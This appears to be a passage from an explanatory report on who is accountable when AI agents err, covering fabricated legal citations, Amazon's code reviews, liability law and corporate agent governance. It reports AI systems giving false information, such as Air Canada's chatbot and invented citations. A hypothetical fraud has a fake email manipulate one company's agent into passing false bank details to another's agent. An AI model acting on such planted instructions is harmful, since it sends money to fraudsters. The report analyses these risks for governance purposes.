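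The count shows that signatures don't prevent every invented citation, but not how many they do prevent, because it leaves out drafts that lawyers corrected before filing. Suppose courts caught 600 lawyers with invented citations. If having to sign had led other lawyers to find and remove invented citations from 5,400 drafts, the signature would have prevented nine errors in ten, but the database would contain the same 600 cases if it had prevented none.

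Nobody knows how many filings used AI, or how many false citations escaped notice. There is also no comparison group of lawyers who don't have to sign. People representing themselves can't serve as one, because they also have to sign their filings in American federal courts and usually have less legal training. Charlotin thinks there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Cases can enter the database long after the decision, so the recent counts may rise and some of the fall may disappear. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 at the end of 2025. Subtracting this year's 1,390 cases from the current total leaves 944 for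 earlier years, so more than 200 of those were probably late additions.

Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools. Lawyers were signing their filings before and after the decline began, so signing is unlikely to have caused it. However, fear of punishment may have grown as more lawyers heard about the sanctions.

A signature also doesn't tell a lawyer what to check. Hicks, who writes for the non-profit Free Law Project, matches four kinds of mistake with the check that would catch each one:

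| Mistake | What catches it |
|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | A free citation lookup |
| The case exists but doesn't support the point | Reading the case |
| A later court overturned the case | A citator, a service that tracks whether decisions still stand |
| The argument harms the client | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

Software can catch the first kind with almost no human effort. Free Law Project's tool for developers compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its collection. A lawyer's judgement is more useful for the last kind, which looks like ordinary legal writing and cites real cases.

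Some courts now ask for more than a general signature. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to one state's court rules that makes lawyers answer for a specific check, by requiring filings to include verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". Vaquill notes that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered requiring a certificate about AI but decided against it. Comparing random samples of filings from courts with and without such rules would show far more about whether the rules reduce errors than counting the lawyers caught.

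### Sign-off on AI-assisted code

Software companies can require a colleague to approve a code change, which is something like a signature. In March 2026, after outages on Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced such a rule. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, junior and mid-level engineers needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

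Amazon called reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools "false", and told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes.

Other reports describe a rule based on how critical the system was. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes a temporary reset covering about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, including those for orders and payments. Engineers had to get two reviews and document a change before deploying it, according to NDTV, which cited Business Insider. If this rule applied to everyone who changed those systems, Amazon could have tightened its reviews without adding a special rule for people using AI. That would reconcile its denial with the internal documents, but Amazon has not confirmed this explanation.

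After an outage in December, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the systems that customers use. The Stack points out that AWS didn't say who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by agents. AWS blamed the outage on an engineer's broader-than-expected permissions, not on the AI agent.

Sign-off by a senior engineer may not have helped much with the outages on Amazon's shopping site. Amazon says only one of them involved AI, and none involved AI-written code. In the outage that involved AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. A senior engineer might have recognised the advice as wrong, or might have trusted the same wiki. Correcting the wiki would have removed the source of the bad advice for everyone who relied on it.

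Reviewers also need time. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon had announced about 30,000 corporate job cuts since October. Roytburg doesn't say how many of those jobs involved reviewing code, but extra approvals are harder to staff when a company is shrinking. The accounts of the reset also don't compare outages before and after it, so it is unclear from them whether the added reviews worked.

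### Taking the blame without having control

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish applied the idea to people who take the blame for automated systems they have little control over, while the systems and their designers escape most of the criticism.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room led the operators to think it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. Much of the blame still fell on the operators.

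Tarnbrook's finance manager is in a similar position. The second compressor invoice would have looked correct on the manager's screen. If the firm only disciplined the manager, the faulty rule would stay in place and the agent would approve the next duplicate.

Tech Policy Press describes the general problem as a person remaining "responsible on paper" while relying too heavily on what a machine produces. But people can also use a lack of control as an excuse. A lawyer can usually look up a citation within minutes and remove it from the brief if the case doesn't exist. It is fair to blame a lawyer who had that control and didn't use it.

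Four conditions distinguish the two situations. Suppose the finance manager has an hour on Thursday to release the batch of 130 payments, or about 28 seconds each.

| Condition | The manager's position now | A fairer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can hold the batch, but can't change the agent's rules | Can hold a single payment and require a change to a rule |
| Information | Sees documents that match | Also sees earlier payments for the same order |
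| Time | Has 28 seconds for each payment | Has several minutes for each payment that software has flagged |
| Manageable workload | Must answer for all 130 payments, however many need attention | Has a maximum number to review, and a deputy who takes the rest |

Time per decision and total workload are separate conditions. A reviewer may have five minutes for each decision and still face more decisions than anyone could examine carefully in a day.

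Owners of agents need the same protection. Suppose that reading samples, checking permissions and dealing with complaints takes three hours a month for each of Tarnbrook's 40 agents. If the head of IT owned all of them, this would take 120 hours a month, or about three-quarters of a full-time job. If each team's manager owned one agent, each would spend three hours a month on it and would also be more likely than the head of IT to know whether its work was any good.

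Automatic transfers can concentrate ownership again without anyone deciding that they should. If a manager has five employees who each sponsor four agents, the manager inherits four agents whenever an employee leaves. A company can prevent this by limiting how many agents one person may own and pausing any that nobody has room to accept.

If Tarnbrook decides that it can't give the finance manager more than an hour for the review, whoever made that decision should have to explain the errors that a longer review would have caught.

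## Who is legally responsible when an agent makes a mistake?

The head of accounts payable can explain Tarnbrook's duplicate payment without having to repay it. The law is mostly about who has to pay.

An AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't own money, make a contract in its own name or be sued. A claim therefore goes to the organisation that used the agent, a company that supplied it or, less often, an individual.

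The word "agent" is confusing here because in law it normally means a person or company that acts for someone else, as an estate agent does for a seller. An AI agent is only software, though a court may treat what it writes as a statement by the company that runs it.

What a claimant has to prove can depend on whether an employee or an AI agent made the mistake. If a Tarnbrook clerk carelessly gives a customer false information, Tarnbrook generally has to pay even if it trained and supervised the clerk well, because employers are liable for their employees' negligence at work. Software can't be negligent in the legal sense, so someone harmed by an AI agent may have to show that the company was careless in choosing, setting up or checking it, which is difficult without seeing the company's records.

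### Four routes

| Route | Who uses it | What they have to show | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The other party to the contract | A broken promise and, for damages, a loss it caused | A vendor promised that its agent would detect duplicate invoices, and it didn't |
| Negligence | Someone to whom the company owed a duty of care | Carelessness that caused foreseeable harm | Tarnbrook's support agent gives the wrong safe pressure for a pump, and the customer's pipes burst |
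| Product liability | Usually an injured person or a consumer | A defect that caused the harm, even if nobody was careless | Faulty control software makes a pump injure someone |
| Regulatory duty | A regulator | A broken rule, even if nobody lost money | A company lets an agent rank job applicants without the oversight the law requires |

Product liability will rarely help a company whose agent has lost it money. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products sold after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. But it compensates only individuals, mainly for injuries and damage to private property, so Tarnbrook couldn't use it to recover £8,400.

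Suppliers can also face claims from people who never bought anything from them. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant's discrimination case against Workday go ahead, on the theory that Workday, whose software employers use to screen applications, was acting as those employers' agent. The judge did not decide whether the software had discriminated. Rulings from 2026 on who pays for an AI agent's mistake are hard to find, so most of the law here comes from older cases and rules.

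### Contracts and the Deloitte refund

A contract that software makes usually binds the company that runs the software. In 2017 a fault on Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, caused a program belonging to the trading firm B2C2 to trade at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and Singapore's highest court ruled in 2020 that this broke its contract with B2C2. To decide whether B2C2 had known about the mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew when writing B2C2's program. That approach suits a program with fixed rules but is harder to apply to a language model, because the person who writes the model's instructions can't know in the same way which contracts it will make.

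A contract can also provide a remedy without a lawsuit. In 2025 Deloitte Australia agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee for a report worth about A$440,000. Deloitte wrote the report for Australia's employment department about a computer system that penalises people on unemployment benefits. A university researcher noticed that the report cited academic work that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. The corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a model from OpenAI.

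The department had paid for a report with accurate references and hadn't received one, so it didn't need to prove in court that anyone had been negligent or that AI had caused the errors. It also said that the report's recommendations were unchanged, which may help explain why the refund was partial. The case is of little help in working out who would be liable for harm to anyone else. Someone who had lost benefits because of a wrong recommendation would have had no contract with Deloitte and would have needed another legal basis for a claim.

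### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its AI is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt looked for a flight on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days, but it linked to a page that said they could not apply after travelling.

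Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for a refund within a week. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused to pay it.

Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

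The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which has five parts:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, as a business dealing with a customer.
2. The chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading.
3. Air Canada had made it negligently.
4. Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The link to the correct page didn't help the airline, because a customer has no reason to trust one part of a website more than another.
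5. Moffatt had lost money as a result.

The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada might have done better with more evidence. It said its contract terms protected it, but that defence failed because the airline didn't produce them. It also offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, and the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure.

The result is sensible but carries little weight as a precedent. Business Law Today points out that it isn't a court decision. The tribunal handles small claims and decided this one on written submissions, and neither side had a lawyer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" that analyses the problem "only rather superficially".

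A higher court might require more proof of carelessness, the third part of the test. The tribunal knew nothing about how Air Canada had built or tested the chatbot, so it seems to have inferred carelessness largely from the wrong answer. An airline that could show thorough testing and a very low error rate would have a better argument that it had taken reasonable care. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. The ruling also concerned a chatbot that gave information, not an agent that took actions.

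### The defence that California removed

California has ruled out one version of Air Canada's argument by statute. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This applies to both an agent's vendor and its customer. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

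Suppose a Californian company's support agent tells a customer to run a pump at twice its safe pressure, and the pump floods the customer's factory.

| The company's argument | Can it make this argument? |
|---|---|
| The agent chose that answer by itself | No |
| The pump had a crack and would have failed anyway | Yes, as evidence about causation |
| Nobody could have foreseen such an answer | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability |
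| The agent's vendor knew about the fault and hid it | Yes, as evidence of someone else's share of the fault |

Under AB 316, a customer still has to prove negligence or another ground for the claim, so the law doesn't make companies liable for everything their agents do. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill notes that people in the state were already responsible for harm caused by their lack of ordinary care.

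The difficult cases will probably be about foreseeability. A company barred from arguing that the agent acted by itself may argue instead that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do, and may use much the same evidence. Courts will have to decide when this is a real argument about foreseeability and when it is the banned defence in different words. The argument should be weak for common mistakes, because any company that uses a language model knows that the model sometimes produces false answers, even if the company can't predict which customer will get one.

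### The EU's duties on human oversight

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, sets duties that apply before anything goes wrong. The strictest are for "high-risk" systems and fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system safely. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

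The deployer's duties are in the European Commission's *Article 26*. It has to:

- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system, and stop using it and report if it may present a serious risk
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months
- tell workers before using the system in their workplace, and tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them.

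These duties address several of the problems researchers have found with human review, but not all. A finance manager could have the competence and authority the law requires but only 28 seconds for each decision. The law also requires "support", but whether that includes enough time is open to interpretation. It sets no minimum share of errors that a reviewer has to catch.

Most office agents are outside these rules. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety-related part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or if its use is on the list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*. The list includes hiring, promotion and dismissal, exam marking, credit scores for individuals, and the pricing of their life and health insurance, but not approving invoices, reviewing code or summarising meetings. The European Commission's *AI Act* says most AI systems pose "limited to no risk".

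A small change in how an agent is used can put it on the high-risk list. Tarnbrook's agent for writing job adverts isn't on the list, but an agent that chooses which people see those adverts would be, even if a person approved its choices. *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk.

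The rules on high-risk AI create a particular problem for shared agents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) says that a system can count as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. A deployer that gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose can also take on the provider's duties. If Tarnbrook had one agent for everybody and the personnel department began using it to rank job applicants, Tarnbrook might have to meet the provider's requirements for a system it had bought to answer questions. A separate recruitment agent would make the boundary between high-risk and other uses clearer. The guidelines are a draft and won't bind the courts even when final.

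The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July postponed them:

| Type of system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses on the Annex III list, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety-related AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay was partly because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one had appeared, on quality management. The amendments didn't change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

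The amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, generally exempts systems already in use before the new dates unless their design changes significantly. Companies often replace the models in their agents, so if a new model counts as a significant change, many agents may not stay exempt for long.

Two lighter duties already cover ordinary agents. Companies must take steps to improve their staff's understanding of AI, and people must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes that the chatbot rules have applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and that the EU AI Act can apply to companies outside the EU if people inside it use the AI's output.

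### When an individual is exposed too

Most employees who oversee an agent won't have to compensate anyone personally. Claimants usually pursue the employer because it has more money and, in most cases, is the party to the contract. Some professionals have duties of their own, such as the lawyers whom courts have fined for invented citations. Senior executives in British finance also have personal duties.

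Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, a financial firm has to record what each senior manager is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can also fine or ban the responsible manager. To do so, the regulator has to show that the firm broke the rule, that the manager was responsible for the activity, and that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. An agent's mistake therefore doesn't by itself make the manager liable.

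A manager who relies on a vendor's assurances about an AI agent could be personally penalised for poor oversight, as a bank executive was in a case that didn't involve AI agents. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved to a new computer system, and many customers lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620, although he hadn't written the faulty system. It found that he had failed to take reasonable steps to make sure the bank managed the risks of outsourcing the work.

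The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat customers, has applied these existing duties to AI. In October 2026 its *AI in financial services* (2026) gave examples of good and poor practice. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in a summary in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), describes the examples as help with applying the existing rules.

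A month later, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for agents. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), the FCA reminded firms that they and their senior managers remain responsible. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange loans or make investments, rather than only give information. Firms have to work out which of these activities need the regulator's authorisation. An agent that didn't need it at launch may need it later if it starts doing more.

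This makes clear who is responsible but not how much they have to do. In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), published shortly before the November statement, Rundle argued that the October examples did little to clarify what the regulator expects. Managers need that clarity because their defence depends on having taken "reasonable steps". If a bank's agent makes 10,000 decisions a day, the manager needs to know whether checking 100 of them is reasonable, but this may not become clear until the regulator fines someone for checking too few.

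Tarnbrook makes pumps, so none of this applies to its finance manager.

### A payment to a fraudster

Suppose Tarnbrook buys seals from Ketterby, another invented company, whose agent answers customers' questions about their accounts. Suppose also that Tarnbrook never set the limit that stops its own agent from changing suppliers' bank details.

1. A fraudster, posing as Ketterby's finance director, emails Ketterby's agent to say that the company has changed banks.
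2. Ketterby's agent passes the new account number to Tarnbrook's agent.
3. Tarnbrook's agent updates the supplier's record and approves a genuine invoice for £9,200.
4. The finance manager releases the payment on Thursday.
5. Two weeks later Ketterby asks why Tarnbrook hasn't paid, and the money has gone.

The fraudster is liable to repay the money but is unlikely to be found. Tarnbrook's bank probably won't have to pay either. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court ruled that a bank generally has no duty to question a payment that its customer has clearly authorised. Britain's compulsory refund scheme for this type of fraud covers only consumers, charities and very small businesses, so a company with 500 employees doesn't qualify.

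That leaves the two companies and their vendors. Under English law, the claims would probably run as follows.

| Claim | What the claimant has to prove | The likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Ketterby asks Tarnbrook for £9,200 | It delivered the seals and the price is due | Tarnbrook paid the account that Ketterby gave it |
| Tarnbrook sues Ketterby for negligence | Ketterby owed it a duty of care and carelessly gave it false details, and it lost money by reasonably relying on them | Tarnbrook should have checked |
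| Either company sues its agent's vendor | The vendor broke a promise in the contract | The contract excludes or limits the vendor's liability |

The first claim depends on whether Tarnbrook could treat the agent's message as Ketterby's instruction. If Ketterby had told customers to use the agent for all payment questions, Tarnbrook would have a good argument that it had already paid. If the agent was only supposed to confirm delivery dates, Tarnbrook would probably have to pay again.

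Tarnbrook could then try the second claim, in negligence, where the court can divide the loss according to fault. If the court found Tarnbrook 40% responsible for changing the bank details without a phone call, Tarnbrook would recover £5,520 of its second payment and lose £3,680. It might try to recover the £3,680 from its own vendor. If the vendor had broken its contract but limited its liability to a year's fees of £3,000, Tarnbrook would still lose £680 and whatever it had spent on the dispute. English courts can strike out an unreasonable limit in a vendor's standard terms, but challenging it could easily cost more than £680.

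In 2018 a US federal appeals court considered a similar fraud involving people rather than agents. One car dealer had bought 20 vehicles from another and sent the payment of about $736,000 to hackers who had taken over the seller's email. The court said that who bears the loss should depend on which dealer could have prevented the fraud by taking reasonable care, and sent the case back for a trial on that question. Courts could apply the same test to two companies' agents.

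In California, AB 316 would stop Ketterby arguing that its agent had acted autonomously. Ketterby could still argue that Tarnbrook was partly at fault.

The contract between Tarnbrook and Ketterby could largely settle who is responsible by stating that new bank details take effect only after the two finance departments have spoken by phone. Tarnbrook would then almost certainly have to pay again, because it had ignored the agreed check. The clause would also give Tarnbrook a good reason to make the call and avoid the loss.

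The logs could change the result as well:

| What the logs show | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The message came from a lookalike address, not from Ketterby's agent | Tarnbrook probably pays again and has little to claim from Ketterby |
| Ketterby's agent sent the message after accepting an unverified email | Tarnbrook's case against Ketterby is stronger |
| The bank warned that the account name didn't match, and Tarnbrook went ahead | Tarnbrook's reliance on the message looks unreasonable |
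| Ketterby deleted its record of the conversation once the dispute had begun | A court may assume that the record would have hurt Ketterby's case |

Companies may delete these records too early. The AI Act's six-month minimum doesn't apply to an invoice agent, and in England a company usually has six years to bring a contract or negligence claim. Keeping every log for that long could be expensive and raise privacy problems. Tarnbrook could instead keep only the messages, approvals and warnings for each change of bank details, and the agent's instructions at the time.

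Neither company can see the whole sequence from its own logs or change the other's agent. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings for agents that work together. One organisation may control them all, several organisations may share an environment with agreed rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority. Tarnbrook and Ketterby have a contract, but it doesn't cover their agents, so they are closer to the third setting than they probably realise. A shared purchasing platform could keep one log that both companies can read, block unverified changes to bank details, and set out in advance who bears the loss if a false change gets through.

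## How are companies changing the way they govern agents?

The fraudulent payment at Tarnbrook went through partly because nobody had stopped its agent from changing suppliers' bank details. Companies are now trying to decide in advance who may set up an agent, what it may access and who is accountable for it. This has created new work for existing executives and some new jobs. Block, a payments company, has also given AI as its reason for removing a layer of managers.

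### Three structures

A company can have a central team that approves and runs every agent, or let each business unit run its own. It can also provide a central platform with common rules and let each unit own the agents it runs on it. Most companies probably mix these approaches. KPMG's small set of superagents would suit a central team. Alcon's 900 agents came from people building whatever they needed, and Shopify's Aquifer is a central platform.

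| Decision | Central team | Separate units | Central platform, unit owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may create an agent? | The central team, when a unit asks | Anyone the unit allows | Anyone the unit allows, within the platform's rules |
| Who grants access? | The central team | The unit, for systems it controls | The manager responsible for the data, with limits that the platform enforces |
| Who accepts the risk? | The executive in charge of the team | The head of the unit | The head of the unit, or a senior executive above a set level of risk |
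| Who pays? | The central budget | The unit | The central budget for the platform, the unit for what its agents use |
| Who can shut it down? | The central team | The unit | Either of them |

A central team applies the same standards everywhere, but it can easily become a bottleneck. Suppose each of Tarnbrook's 40 agents needs one change a month, and the team takes half a day to make and check it. These changes alone would take 20 days of work a month, which is a full-time job. The team also takes the blame when an agent fails and gets little of the benefit when one works, so it has good reason to refuse requests. Gartner warns that employees who can't work with approved tools will probably go around the controls and use "shadow AI", tools the company hasn't approved.

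Separate units are faster, and the head of accounts payable knows more about invoices than any central team. But a unit can accept risks that fall on everyone else. If the sales department gives an agent the full customer list and the list leaks, the whole firm could lose customers.

A central platform with unit owners avoids the worst problems of both approaches, though it can leave gaps between the platform engineers and the unit owners. When Tarnbrook's agent paid for the compressor twice, platform engineers would have seen an agent working within its permissions, and accounts payable would have seen matching documents. Each could have assumed that the other was checking the rule about invoice numbers. But once somebody found the fault, the engineers could have searched every other agent's instructions for the same rule.

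If a central budget covers all token costs, the sales department has no reason to switch off an agent that costs £2,000 a month and saves £500 of staff time. The consulting firm Bain recommends tracking these costs for each workflow. It also argues that the chief executive should be personally responsible for AI risk and decide how much of it the company will accept. A chief executive can decide that no agent may change bank details without a phone call, but someone closer to the work has to notice when an agent's instructions are out of date.

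### Gartner's 13% and its six steps

In its announcement forecasting 150,000 agents per company, Gartner reported that only 13% of organisations thought they had the right governance for agents. The announcement doesn't say how many people Gartner surveyed, who they were or what they were asked. The figure also measures organisations' confidence in their governance, which may have little to do with its quality. A company that has just counted its agents properly for the first time may well feel less confident than one that has never counted them.

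Gartner recommends six steps:

1. Set rules for who can build and share agents, and which systems they can connect to.
2. Build a central inventory that includes unapproved agents.
3. Give each agent an identity and permissions, review them, and retire agents that are no longer needed.
4. Control what information agents can reach, and keep it up to date.
5. Monitor agents, and correct any that go beyond their purpose.
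6. Train employees and help them share what works.

Gartner's advice is closest to a central platform with unit owners, because it recommends common rules but advises against blocking agents. Some of the steps address problems that have already occurred, such as the outdated wiki that contributed to one of Amazon's outages. Monitoring for agents that exceed their purpose would not have caught the duplicate compressor payment, because the agent was following its instructions.

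### Registers and maintenance staff

An inventory of this kind, or agent register, can be as simple as one ownership record for each agent, like the one for Tarnbrook's invoice agent. Finding the agents is harder. A company that adds an entry only when somebody asks to build an agent may miss those that come inside suppliers' software and those that employees create without telling anyone. Gartner therefore suggests using software that searches a company's systems for agents.

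The register then needs to be kept up to date. If one in five employees changes jobs each year, about eight of Tarnbrook's 40 entries will name the wrong owner after a year unless somebody corrects them.

Companies also need people to maintain the agents, as Every's engineers do. Bain estimates, as a rule of thumb, that building an agent is about 20% of the work, testing it 60% and monitoring it 20%. Bain gives no data to support this, and since it also says that monitoring never stops, monitoring's share must grow the longer an agent runs. But most of the work probably does come after an agent is built, and this affects whom a company should hire. An engineer can build an invoice agent, but testing it takes somebody who knows which invoices the firm should have paid.

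Surveys that count registers or maintenance jobs are hard to find. The closest figure comes from OutSystems, which found that 12% of organisations had a central platform to control sprawl, but a company can keep a register without such a platform.

### Security chiefs, chief AI officers and boards

In Splunk's *The CISO Report* (2026), 96% of chief information security officers said they were responsible for AI governance and risk management. Oxford Economics surveyed the 650 officers, in nine countries, in July and August 2025 for Splunk, which sells security software. Only 6% were using agents in their own security work at the time, so most were answering about AI in general.

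The 96% also doesn't mean that security chiefs govern AI alone. Splunk describes them sitting on committees with other departments to review proposed uses of AI. If Oxford Economics had asked chief information officers or heads of legal departments whether they were responsible for AI governance, many would probably have said yes too.

HiddenLayer (2026), which sells security software for AI, surveyed 250 IT and security leaders and reported that 73% of organisations had internal conflict over who owns AI security controls. This is consistent with the earlier result, because one would expect conflict if several executives each believe they are responsible.

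The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, uses both figures in a paper. The group also attributes to HiddenLayer a breakdown of how often the chief information officer, the chief technology officer or the security chief is in charge. HiddenLayer's announcement of its results contains no such breakdown, so it is unclear where those numbers came from.

Security chiefs are well placed to decide what an agent can access, but less so to judge whether it does its job. The duplicate compressor payment, for example, involved no attacker, leaked data or broken permission. Security chiefs may also be too cautious. In Splunk's survey, 78% worried about personal liability for security incidents, up from 56% a year earlier. Someone with that worry has little to gain from approving a useful but risky agent.

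A chief AI officer may be too willing to approve agents, because companies create the job to decide where to use AI and to get results from it. IBM reported in 2025 that 26% of the organisations it surveyed had a chief AI officer, up from 11% in 2023, and the share has probably risen since. If the officer's bonus depends on how many employees use agents, somebody else should have the power to refuse a dangerous agent.

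Splunk describes boards ordering companies to use AI, but those boards are also supposed to check that managers control the risks. No board can examine agents one by one, but Tarnbrook's directors could ask for a short list of the agents that can move money or change bank details, with the error rate from each one's monthly sample. They would learn more from this than from the number of agents in use.

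### Rubrik's 23%

Only 23% of organisations have control over agents, according to a widely repeated figure from Rubrik Zero Labs' *The State of the Agent* (2026). Rubrik Zero Labs surveyed 1,625 IT and security leaders through the polling firm Wakefield Research. Rubrik sells software that monitors agents, restricts them and reverses their mistakes.

The description of the 23% became stronger as it spread:

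| Where it appeared | What the 23% had |
|---|---|
| Rubrik's full report | "Complete oversight" |
| Rubrik's press release | "Full visibility" |
| A news article based on ZDNET's story | "Complete control" |

Seeing what an agent does doesn't mean being able to control it. Tarnbrook could log every payment the agent approved even if nobody could stop that agent individually. Developments Today's *The agent boom is becoming a management problem*, the news article in the table, reports that roughly three in four managers lack complete control. It leaves out that 80% of respondents reported complete or strong oversight, including 57% who said theirs was strong but not complete, which makes the finding much less alarming.

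Rubrik Zero Labs considers even these answers too optimistic. It could be right, because managers can't report agents they don't know about. However, Rubrik also benefits if customers doubt their own controls.

The survey's finding about reversing mistakes also changed. In the full report, 88% of respondents wanted an "undo" button for an agent's actions and none had one. In the press release, Rubrik (2026) reported that 88% could not reverse those actions without disrupting their systems. It is hard to believe that none of 1,625 organisations could reverse any of an agent's actions, since programmers routinely undo changes to code. Respondents may have understood the question to mean a single button that works everywhere, which is roughly what Rubrik sells.

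The worst result for agents is that 81% of respondents said agents took more time to audit and monitor than they were meant to save. But IT and security staff do much of the monitoring and may not see the time other departments save. Rubrik Zero Labs itself suspects that business leaders and IT staff see the benefits differently.

### Block's reorganisation

Most of these changes give people more to do, but Block, which owns Square and Cash App, expects AI to make some managers unnecessary. In February 2026 it announced it was cutting more than 4,000 of its more than 10,000 employees (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block*). Jack Dorsey, the chief executive, attributed the decision to AI.

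Dorsey then explained the new structure in an essay with Roelof Botha of the investment firm Sequoia. Dorsey and Botha, in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, argue that companies have middle managers mainly because somebody has to pass information up and down. Block's employees work remotely, so their decisions, plans and code all leave records. Block intends to have AI turn those records into a constantly updated picture of the company, which would tell people what they used to learn from a manager. The essay describes three roles:

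- **Individual contributors** build and run one part of the system.
- **Directly responsible individuals** own a problem, such as why a certain kind of merchant is leaving, for perhaps 90 days. They can call on people from several teams.
- **Player-coaches** do technical work themselves and also help their colleagues develop.

Dorsey and Botha see "no need for a permanent middle management layer". They still want people to make ethical and high-stakes decisions, and they admit that parts of the plan "will likely break before they work". They don't explain who would own the agents. If a directly responsible individual sets up an agent to watch for departing merchants, somebody has to take it over when that person's 90-day assignment ends.

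There is less evidence about what has changed since the announcement. In Sequoia's *Jack Dorsey*, a podcast interview, Dorsey estimated that the maximum depth from the chief executive to any employee was "probably five" levels. An ordinary hierarchy can be just as flat. If every manager has six direct reports, five levels below the chief executive can hold more than 9,000 people, and Block has about 6,000. The number of levels therefore can't show whether AI has taken over any of the managers' work.

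The financial results are real measurements, but they don't isolate the effect of the reorganisation either. Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, defended the cuts by pointing to gross profit per employee. According to Fortune (2026), this was about $1 million in 2025 and would reach about $2 million in 2026 if Block met its targets. Cutting 40% of the staff would raise the figure to about $1.67 million without any growth in gross profit, and 20% growth would bring it to $2 million.

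Block's gross profit grew by 22% in the third quarter from a year earlier. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the rise in adjusted operating profit almost entirely to Cash App's lending business, which issued 40% more in consumer loans. Shaju and Srivastava (2026), in *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*, also credit steady consumer spending. Spending on product development fell by 11%, according to 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), which takes the results as a sign that AI is making up for the lost staff. That may be partly true, but any company that dismissed engineers and kept selling what they had built would see the same results for a while.

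Ahuja also said that developers' speed had risen by more than 40% since September, according to *Block Slashes Staff as Primary Banking Actives Jump 22% to 9.3M* (PYMNTS), published when Block announced the cuts. If so, the improvement came before the reorganisation and can't be a result of it. In August, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (Adams, 2026) reported Dorsey saying that the smaller company was shipping products faster.

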